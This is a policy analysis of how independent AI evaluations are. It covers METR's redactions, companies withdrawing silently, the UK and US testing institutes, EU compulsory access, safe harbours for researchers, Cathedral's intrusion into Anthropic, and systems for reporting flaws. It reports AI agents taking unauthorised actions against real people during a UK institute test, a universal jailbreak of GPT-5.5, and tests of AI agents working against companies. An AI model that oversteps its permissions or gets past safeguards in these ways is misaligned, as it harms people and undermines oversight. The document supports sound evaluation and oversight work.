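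Readers who know that evidence was withheld still don't know what it contains. A hidden document might support the evaluator's conclusion, weaken it, or show that the evaluator misunderstood the data. METR says it took the redacted evidence into account, so readers who trust METR need not assume that this evidence undermines its conclusions. A longer list of what was withheld would do little to help those who doubt METR's judgement.

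Describing a redaction can also reveal the information it was meant to protect. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a chart showing how a particular training method improved results, competitors would know that the method worked. METR acknowledged that, for this reason, it had trouble describing some redactions clearly. Descriptions may therefore be least informative when the redacted evidence is most sensitive.

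The evaluator also decides which redactions are important enough to mention, and may misjudge this. An evaluator that reached its conclusion early might regard a conflicting document as insignificant and honestly report that no important finding depended on it. Listing every redaction with a short reason would rely less on the evaluator's judgement, though readers might learn no more from a long list of vague entries.

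If a company's staff do not mention an internal test, an evaluator such as METR cannot report that it asked for the results and the company refused, because it does not know the test exists. A second evaluator with the same confidential access could catch some mistakes and might ask for different documents. That would give the public a check on the first evaluator's interpretation without showing competitors the evidence.

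### A company that leaves unseen

Suppose five companies join an assessment of how well they detect AI agents working against them. The evaluator runs the same tests at each. Two companies miss 5% of the agents' attempts at misconduct, two miss 10%, and the fifth misses 80%. The fifth company withdraws before publication, which its contract allows it to do without anyone learning that it took part.

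The published report covers four of the five companies evaluated. Everything it says about those four is accurate, but it makes the industry look much safer than the evaluator knows it to be. The average miss rate is 7.5% for the four companies and 22% for all five. A legislator who reads that no participant had a serious failure might conclude that the industry does not need regulation.

Readers might notice that the fifth company is absent, but companies can be absent for many reasons. The following example shows how much knowing the reason would help. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies join such assessments, and that 20% of participants and 20% of non-participants have a serious problem. Every participant with a serious problem leaves before publication, and so do 10% of the other participants, perhaps because of ordinary legal disputes.

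| What readers know about a company | Companies | With a serious problem | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report covers it | 360 | 0 | 0% |
| The report does not cover it, for unknown reasons | 640 | 200 | 31% |
| It never joined | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| It joined and then left | 140 | 100 | 71% |

A company that leaves silently appears in the second row, where it looks only slightly worse than one that never took part. If readers knew it had left, they would have good reason to ask why. A departure would not prove that anything was wrong, because some companies leave for innocent reasons, but the company could explain why it left.

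Asking the evaluator may not help. Under METR's confidentiality policy, as described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has supplied an unreleased model. METR also warns staff that confirming they do not have access to something can reveal information. That caution makes sense for unreleased products, but an evaluator that applied it to a company's withdrawal could not answer a journalist's questions about it.

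The right to leave may also affect what is published about companies that stay. While the evaluator and the company settle the final wording, both know that the company can still remove its results. An evaluator who has spent months on the work may prefer publishing a mild paragraph to publishing nothing about the company, even if the company never mentions leaving.

The best argument for a silent exit is that nervous companies might otherwise refuse to join, and a report on four companies may be better than none. But the evaluator could still publish how many companies started. In the example, readers who learned that five had joined and four remained would know there was a 71% chance that the missing company had a serious problem, but not which company it was.

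It would be better to name the participants at the start and report any later departure, with or without a reason. Some companies would refuse to join on those terms, particularly if they suspected a bad result. But most would have to decide before seeing the evaluator's findings, so their absence would distort the report much less than a departure after seeing them.

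## Government testing institutes

Governments also test AI models, and they pay their testers from taxes, so a developer cannot offer these testers a larger fee or threaten to end their contract. But the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. They also answer to governments that have their own interests in how AI companies fare.

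### Staff, budgets and agreements

UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. No statute entitles the institute to access any of them before release.

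Much of this work concerns threats to national security. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

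CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The American centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National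 Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which private evaluators often struggle to get. NIST's announcement contains no terms on publication.

CAISI reached 40 evaluations about 21 months after its first agreements. At that pace, $10 million a year would allow about $440,000 per evaluation, including salaries, if the centre did nothing else. That may not be enough, since models did much better in the British institute's simulated cyberattacks when it raised the budget. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded institute could therefore publish overly reassuring findings even if no one pressured it.

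### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Public funding means that testers do not need a fee from the developer, but it does not determine which version of a model they see or when. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed how much the version and timing can matter.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute found GPT-5.5 to be the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had kept a similarly capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from users it had not vetted.

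The institute tested those safeguards too, and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The institute could not confirm this, because it was unable to test the final configuration properly.

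Government testers found the weakness, but testers recruited by OpenAI vouched for the fix. OpenAI's assurance was also fairly narrow, because blocking every verified jailbreak does not show that a new search, which the institute could have run, would find no others.

A retest need not have taken long. Suppose that experts like the institute's take six hours on average to break the original safeguards, and that they are equally likely to succeed in any hour. If OpenAI's changes had achieved nothing, the chance of searching for another 18 hours without success would be *e*^(−18/6), or about 5%. A few days of access to the final version could therefore have given fairly strong evidence that the changes had helped. The six-hour average is uncertain because it rests on one success, which may have been lucky, but even a rough retest would have given readers more information.

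In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI's monitoring of users added some protection. His main objection was that OpenAI did not have to listen to the institute, and that no developer should make such a decision alone.

The case supports his view of the obligation. It also shows an advantage of government testing, because the public learned that the jailbreak existed, how quickly the institute had found it, and that nobody in government had verified the fix. Many of the private testers discussed earlier would have needed the developer's permission to disclose all three facts.

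### Interference by another government

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute's testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico story summarised in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reportedly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason for the American review: "Because they're American companies".

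According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The security argument is reasonable, because a government may want to repair its own systems before more people get a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. But the British institute had no say in the decision, and even a short hold can use up all the time for testing. About two and a half weeks passed between the two newspaper reports. Outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a hold of that length could have covered their whole engagement.

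The developer's home government cannot tell a foreign institute what to conclude, which is one advantage over a domestic institute. But the September episode suggests that the home government may not need to, since it can ask the developer to withhold the model.

### Who decides what is published

Britain's AI Security Institute has published unflattering findings about its own work as well as about companies. Its *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action. Staff noticed on 28 July 2026, contained the incident within about an hour and published their account a week later.

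The disclosure gives readers some reason to trust the institute. It also gives developers fair grounds to ask how a government will contain their models before they hand over versions without safeguards.

CAISI has become much less open. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

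The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a second testing process, which is classified and measures models' hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

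In a letter released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd interpreted the order as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that open findings help American companies and researchers compete.

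In August, a White House official said the government had finalised its voluntary AI safety tests but did not immediately explain how it would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The testing framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

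CAISI still makes some of its work public. In November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, two weeks after the executive order.

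If the centre publishes its findings about Chinese models but withholds those about American models, its reports could mislead readers even if they are all accurate. A customer would see a list of weaknesses in Chinese products and no comparable list for American ones.

When a government institute does not publish its findings, the developer can also be the only source for them. When the US lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 at the end of June, the public learned from Anthropic that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the model's safeguards. Anthropic may have reported their view accurately, but readers could not check its account against a report by CAISI.

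### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Commission has powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can do this when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing access.

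| Means of influence | British and American institutes | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer can decline to take part | The Commission chooses its own staff and experts |
| Payment | The government pays | The Commission pays |
| Scope and access | The developer and the institute negotiate them | The Commission can demand access, within the limits of the Act |
| Publication | Agreements and the government's own decisions determine it | The Commission decides but must protect trade secrets |
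| Future work | Access to the next model depends on goodwill | Access does not depend on goodwill |

Compulsory access matters most in the last row of the table, because the Commission's experts could publish a harsh report about one model and still demand access to the next. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.5, the Commission could also insist on testing the final configuration if one of the legal grounds applied.

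Compelling developers to give access also has drawbacks. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may not be able to demand access to an unreleased model. Testers who rely on voluntary agreements can see such a model weeks before launch. The exemption also makes it uncertain how far the Commission could investigate models that a company uses only internally, and some of the most serious recent incidents began with models used this way.

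A company that is legally obliged to cooperate may do only what the law requires. METR learned much of what it knows about Anthropic by interviewing employees, and people tend to be less forthcoming with an investigator who can fine their employer. The Act allows the Commission to hold a structured dialogue before it demands access, which may help.

The Commission had not announced a fine or a market restriction under these powers by early December 2026, four months after they took effect. The powers may already make companies more cooperative, but nobody can yet tell how the Commission would act if a popular model failed its evaluation. The Commission does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it is subject to political pressure. Most of the leading developers are American, so restricting one of their models could start a trade dispute, while leniency towards a European company would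 look like favouritism.

### Governments' own conflicts of interest

Many governments want their national AI industry to succeed. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping ensure American "dominance" of international standards. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes AI as a race and adds, "We intend to win it." A finding that a leading American model is unsafe would help a foreign regulator argue for the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to resist.

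Britain has a milder version of this conflict. It has fewer leading developers to protect, so a harsh finding would usually concern an American company. But the department that runs the AI Security Institute also set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025, with up to £500 million in funding, and the institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it might test.

Governments also buy the models they test. Transformer noted in April 2026 that the NSA was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Six weeks later, the executive order gave the NSA its central role in assessing such models. An agency that relies on a model has good reason to find its flaws but may prefer to keep them secret, particularly if a rival's military uses the same model.

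A defence department that buys a model may also see the developer's safeguards as interference, even if a safety tester counts them as protection. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a June 2026 memorandum that requires the government to end AI programmes with unauthorised corporate provisions, apparently meaning limits that a company places on how officials use its model.

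Politicians can influence a testing institute through its leadership. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director. According to two anonymous former officials cited by ABC News, the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, with an institute gaining a larger budget but losing some of its freedom to publish.

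In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could have new AI models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. If officials help decide who may use a model, the results of a safety test also reflect on their own decision.

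Staff move between these institutes and the industry, as they do at private evaluators. Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department first chose to run CAISI in April, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre, now runs an AI company (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). The British institute would struggle to test advanced models without people who have built them, but its experts may expect to earn much more if they return to a developer. Public funding does not remove the temptation to return, and modest public salaries may increase it.

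### Secrecy and the case for state testing

The strongest reason for governments to do some of this work themselves is that parts of it require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, a tester needs to know the correct answer, which may be classified. CAISI's agreements allow for tests in classified settings. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI can also call on a group of experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and other agencies. Few private evaluators could assemble such a group or lawfully share classified material with it.

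This argument applies to only part of the institutes' work. Testers don't need classified knowledge to find out whether a safeguard fails or a model cheats. The British institute could also tell the public that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards without explaining how.

Governments may also lack the capacity to test AI models well. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies setting up the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff under Trump.

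Errors in classified tests are harder for outsiders to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and don't need money from AI developers. But they depend on the Department of Defense, so they would be better placed to catch technical mistakes than to resist pressure from a government that wants to use the model.

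Involving several governments would protect better against that pressure. If British and American testers examined the same model and each could publish, neither government could easily bury a bad result. The two countries' institutes did publish joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Their more recent cooperation has been on methods. In July 2026 a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods make results easier to compare, but only if the institutes get access to the same models and their governments let them publish.

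## Research without the developer's invitation

A government institute needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model, and sometimes its own government's consent to publish. A researcher who buys an ordinary account for a released product needs neither. They can choose the question, keep testing as long as their money lasts, and publish without sending the company a draft, but nobody has promised them access, payment or protection.

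The greatest advantage of working without an invitation may be that researchers choose their own questions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the artist Reid Southen helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". A company facing copyright claims has little reason to commission that study. Other outsiders found that the safeguards of released models were weaker in languages with little training data. Outside researchers can also retest a product after each update, when the people who tested it before release have usually moved on.

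### Terms of use, suspensions and the law

Most uninvited research breaks the developer's terms of service. Stanford HAI points out that companies' policies bar researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. A company can respond by closing the researcher's account or suing.

Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing a suspended account can cost hundreds of dollars, and companies may also block the user's credit card and email address. Longpre and colleagues knew of other suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons.

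Losing an account can end a researcher's other projects too. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore choose milder subjects or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the co-authors, including Southen, and their colleagues. The co-authors were campaigning for protection, which may have biased their account, but they also could not hear from people who had been too worried to start. They acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, but this offers limited reassurance because researchers cannot know beforehand whether it will enforce them against a particular study.

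Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer system without authorisation or goes beyond the access allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to tricking a chatbot, but when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence.

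In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek criminal charges under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes studying problems such as racial bias in a chatbot's answers.

### Academic access programmes

Developers offer some academics free use of their models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* provides up to $1,000 in credits for its public models. The credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI does not extend or renew them. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that non-profits and people with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation can apply. An independent artist like Southen probably could not.

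A $1,000 grant pays for many short questions but few tests of agents. If one attempt at a long task cost $5, the grant would buy 200 attempts, which would give only an 18% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If tokens cost $5 per million, using the UK AI Security Institute's 100-million-token budget for simulated cyberattacks just once would cost $500, half the grant.

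OpenAI selects recipients four times a year and contacts only the successful applicants. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped. They could not show that it did, but unexplained rejections make the suspicion hard to dispel.

These researchers can publish more freely than contracted testers. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its products and does not ask to approve papers. It asks researchers to report safety problems immediately, and says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse. That could mean fixing the flaw or closing the researcher's account. Researchers who receive the credits must still follow the usage rules, even though OpenAI lists misuse and adversarial inputs among the subjects it wants people to study. A researcher whom OpenAI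 warns or suspends can appeal to OpenAI.

According to Anthropic in 2025, its External Researcher Access Program offers free credits for safety and alignment research but no access to unreleased or experimental models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to o3-mini and other forthcoming models. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted their use of the models to safety research and allowed the company to review their prompts and end their access, which put them in much the same position as contracted testers.

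*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looked at ten providers' and funders' programmes in December 2025, including credits from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It found that none offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and that no commercial programme had published its own rules on what recipients may publish. OpenAI's general policy only partly fills that gap.

Developers can be more generous to scientists who use their models than to those who study them. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, while OpenAI offers at most $1,000 for research on its models. OpenAI has a separate programme that gives academics access, training and support for scientific work, according to R&D World. A developer may gain paying customers when scientists adopt its product and lose some when a study reports its flaws.

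### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. Under the legal promise, a company would not threaten or sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would make no claim under the copyright act against researchers who bypassed technical protections, and would treat the research as authorised under computer fraud law. It would waive, for the research only, any of its terms that prohibited the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

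Under the technical promise, which concerns accounts, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise people for good-faith research, and would not restrict a study because the results might harm its interests. It would offer an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals. Researchers who lost an account could appeal through a transparent process, and the company would reinstate those it had penalised wrongly.

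In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid damaging systems or violating anyone's privacy. They would have to keep the details of any flaw secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

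The proposed legal safe harbour depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When it was proposed, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. Longpre and colleagues considered ending this discretion the safe harbour's most important condition, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested two ways to give outsiders a say in which researchers have accounts. Universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National AI Research Resource could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse by those they approved. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could decide whom to admit but let outsiders review appeals. Advance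 approval gives researchers more certainty, but a company could still choose only friendly universities as partners.

A court would have the final say on whether the legal promise covered a researcher, so even one who had followed every rule might have to pay a lawyer to prove it. A company's promise also could not prevent a criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours.

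More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had helped write the proposal, then took it to the US government in a policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

### Protection available now

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbour's scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that its customers can adopt for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). The table compares this statement with the 2024 proposal and the policy that Anthropic published for its public bounty in May 2026.

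| Protection | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's public bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal action by the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic finds good faith |
| Research on harmful or unwanted answers | Covered | Covered | Out of scope |
| Waiver of terms of use | Yes, for the research only | Yes, on a limited basis | None stated |
| Protection from suspension | Reasonable efforts, appeals and reinstatement | No separate promise | None stated |
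| Who decides on good faith | Not the company alone | Nobody named | Anthropic alone |

A company that adopts HackerOne's wording gives researchers most of the legal promise, but much less help with their accounts. Waiving the terms of use removes one reason for a suspension, but a researcher locked out by an automated system has no guaranteed appeal. Under HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, the two sides should consult common best practice if they disagree about good faith (HackerOne), but they may well disagree about what best practice is.

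Anthropic's May policy did not include the AI statement, although HackerOne hosts the programme. Anthropic would "generally presume" good faith in anyone who followed its rules, but it kept the final decision for itself.

All these promises are voluntary. The Justice Department's policy is a statement about how prosecutors will act, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### Misuse and dangerous details

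One objection to a company's legal promise not to sue people who report flaws is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which investigators can examine afterwards. Someone who used a model to commit fraud would have broken the conditions and could still face a lawsuit. This defence of the legal promise is convincing, and a criminal who already risks prison gains little from such a promise.

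It is less convincing for the technical promise, because the company has to decide whether to leave an account open before it knows how the owner will use the answers. Suppose automated filters flag 10,000 accounts for dangerous questions about biology, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. A check that correctly clears 90% of the researchers and wrongly clears 2% of the others would exempt 90 researchers and 198 other people, so fewer than one in three exempted users would be a researcher.

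Advance approval could change those numbers greatly. If only 100 of the others were willing to apply under their real names, the same check would admit 90 researchers and two of the others. For the most dangerous subjects, the extra safety seems worth the loss of freedom. For a study of bias or plagiarism, a wrongly cleared account would do so little harm that letting researchers appeal after a suspension should be enough.

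The norm of publishing a flaw after 90 days comes from ordinary software, where a company can usually send customers a fix. AI developers may still have no complete fix for a jailbreak after 90 days. A researcher could then publish only how often the safeguards failed, and give the working method to the developer and a trusted body that could confirm it. Longpre and colleagues allow for stricter rules on the most dangerous exploits but leave the content of those rules to each disclosure policy. If the developer alone wrote them, it could classify any embarrassing finding as too dangerous to publish.

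### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 tested how well such rules work when money and reputations are at stake. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting unit, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral had no individual contract but was working under Anthropic's public bug bounty, so it was between an invited tester and an uninvited one. It targeted Anthropic's business systems, not the behaviour of a model.

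Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems through an outside supplier's business software, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The Washington Post*. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached its AI code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

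Cathedral and Anthropic agreed that the weakness was real. Cathedral presented the intrusion as a warning to American companies that ordinary office software could endanger the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not truthfully disclosed everything it did. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

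Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so a dramatic finding is good advertising. Its figure of less than 12 hours may also make the agents look more capable than they were. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic would prefer customers to think the intrusion was minor. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies struggle with this.

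Stamos's review helps with the question of importance, but the question of conduct is harder because Anthropic's rules and Cathedral's defence use different standards. In May, Anthropic told researchers to avoid accessing any communications or data on its systems "unless such access is inadvertent", and to exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove it exists. A researcher who deliberately opened one salary record to prove that a flaw was serious might meet Cathedral's "absolute minimum" standard and still break Anthropic's rule.

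The 2024 proposal might not have protected Cathedral either, because it would have required the researchers to stop as soon as a flaw exposed confidential data. Whether they did depends on what they opened, in what order, and whether they already knew that the access worked. Activity logs could show much of this, but under the May policy Anthropic alone would interpret them, even though the embarrassing flaw was its own. An independent reviewer with access to both sides' logs could have ruled on the conduct without publishing any confidential data.

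The case also shows how hard it can be to recognise a researcher during an intrusion. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Its bounty rules require researchers to use a HackerOne email address for any accounts they create and to label their network requests with their username. These labels help staff identify a known researcher, but an attacker could copy them, so the company was right to cut off access before establishing the motive. A safe harbour should protect the researcher from punishment afterwards, but it need not require a company to let an intruder keep access.

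### Flaws that affect several companies

The software that Cathedral's agents exploited had other customers besides Anthropic, and HackerOne notes that a company cannot authorise AI research on someone else's systems. A promise from Anthropic would therefore not bind the supplier. Researchers face the same difficulty when one jailbreak works on several developers' models, because they have to tell every affected company and each may have different rules.

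Paying a bounty for a flaw does not ensure that users learn of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes related flaws in AI agents from the three companies. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the bug report and later paid $500. None of the three companies published an advisory or an entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws, so customers using older versions might never learn that they were exposed.

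Many of the people behind the safe-harbour proposal addressed this problem in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports, bounties covering a wider range of flaws, and a centre to coordinate disclosure among the companies affected. In 2026, several of them released FLARE-AI, which implements part of that plan.

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The study also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect those competitors.

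FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. A reporter first answers whether the flaw has caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else completes at least six fields and can then send the report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally.

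Sending a report to several recipients makes it harder for one developer to suppress the finding, which is the main gain for independence. It also increases the risk of a leak: if each of ten recipients had a 2% chance of leaking the report before the flaw was fixed, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Someone also has to agree on a publication date with all the companies. FLARE-AI does not do this, but a reporter can include the CERT Coordination Center, which does it for ordinary software.

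Security researchers tested early versions of the reporting form with real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. It gives no legal protection to people who report flaws, and Longpre and colleagues still consider a safe harbour essential.

### Who is left out

Legal protection and a good reporting form help only people who have the resources to do the research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It distinguished authority over a test's design from control of the computing, data, funding and model access needed to run it. African teams led the design of eight projects but fully controlled the resources in only two. Those two were the only projects whose independence the study rated as high.

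One project, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The other, led by South African universities, analysed the sentiment of social media posts using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Useful independent work can therefore be fairly cheap. But neither project tested a leading developer's newest model for dangerous abilities, which would cost far more.

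Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, was less independent. African researchers designed it, but several co-authors worked for OpenAI, and the team used free OpenAI credits to test models that included OpenAI's own. They published without restriction, but OpenAI could have ended the work by withdrawing access. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support, and a team funded this way has to spend time on applications that a richer institution can spend on testing.

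The study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so its link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, as it acknowledges. It also treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. Sunbird still needs a new grant to continue, so its high rating applies more to the current project than to its future.

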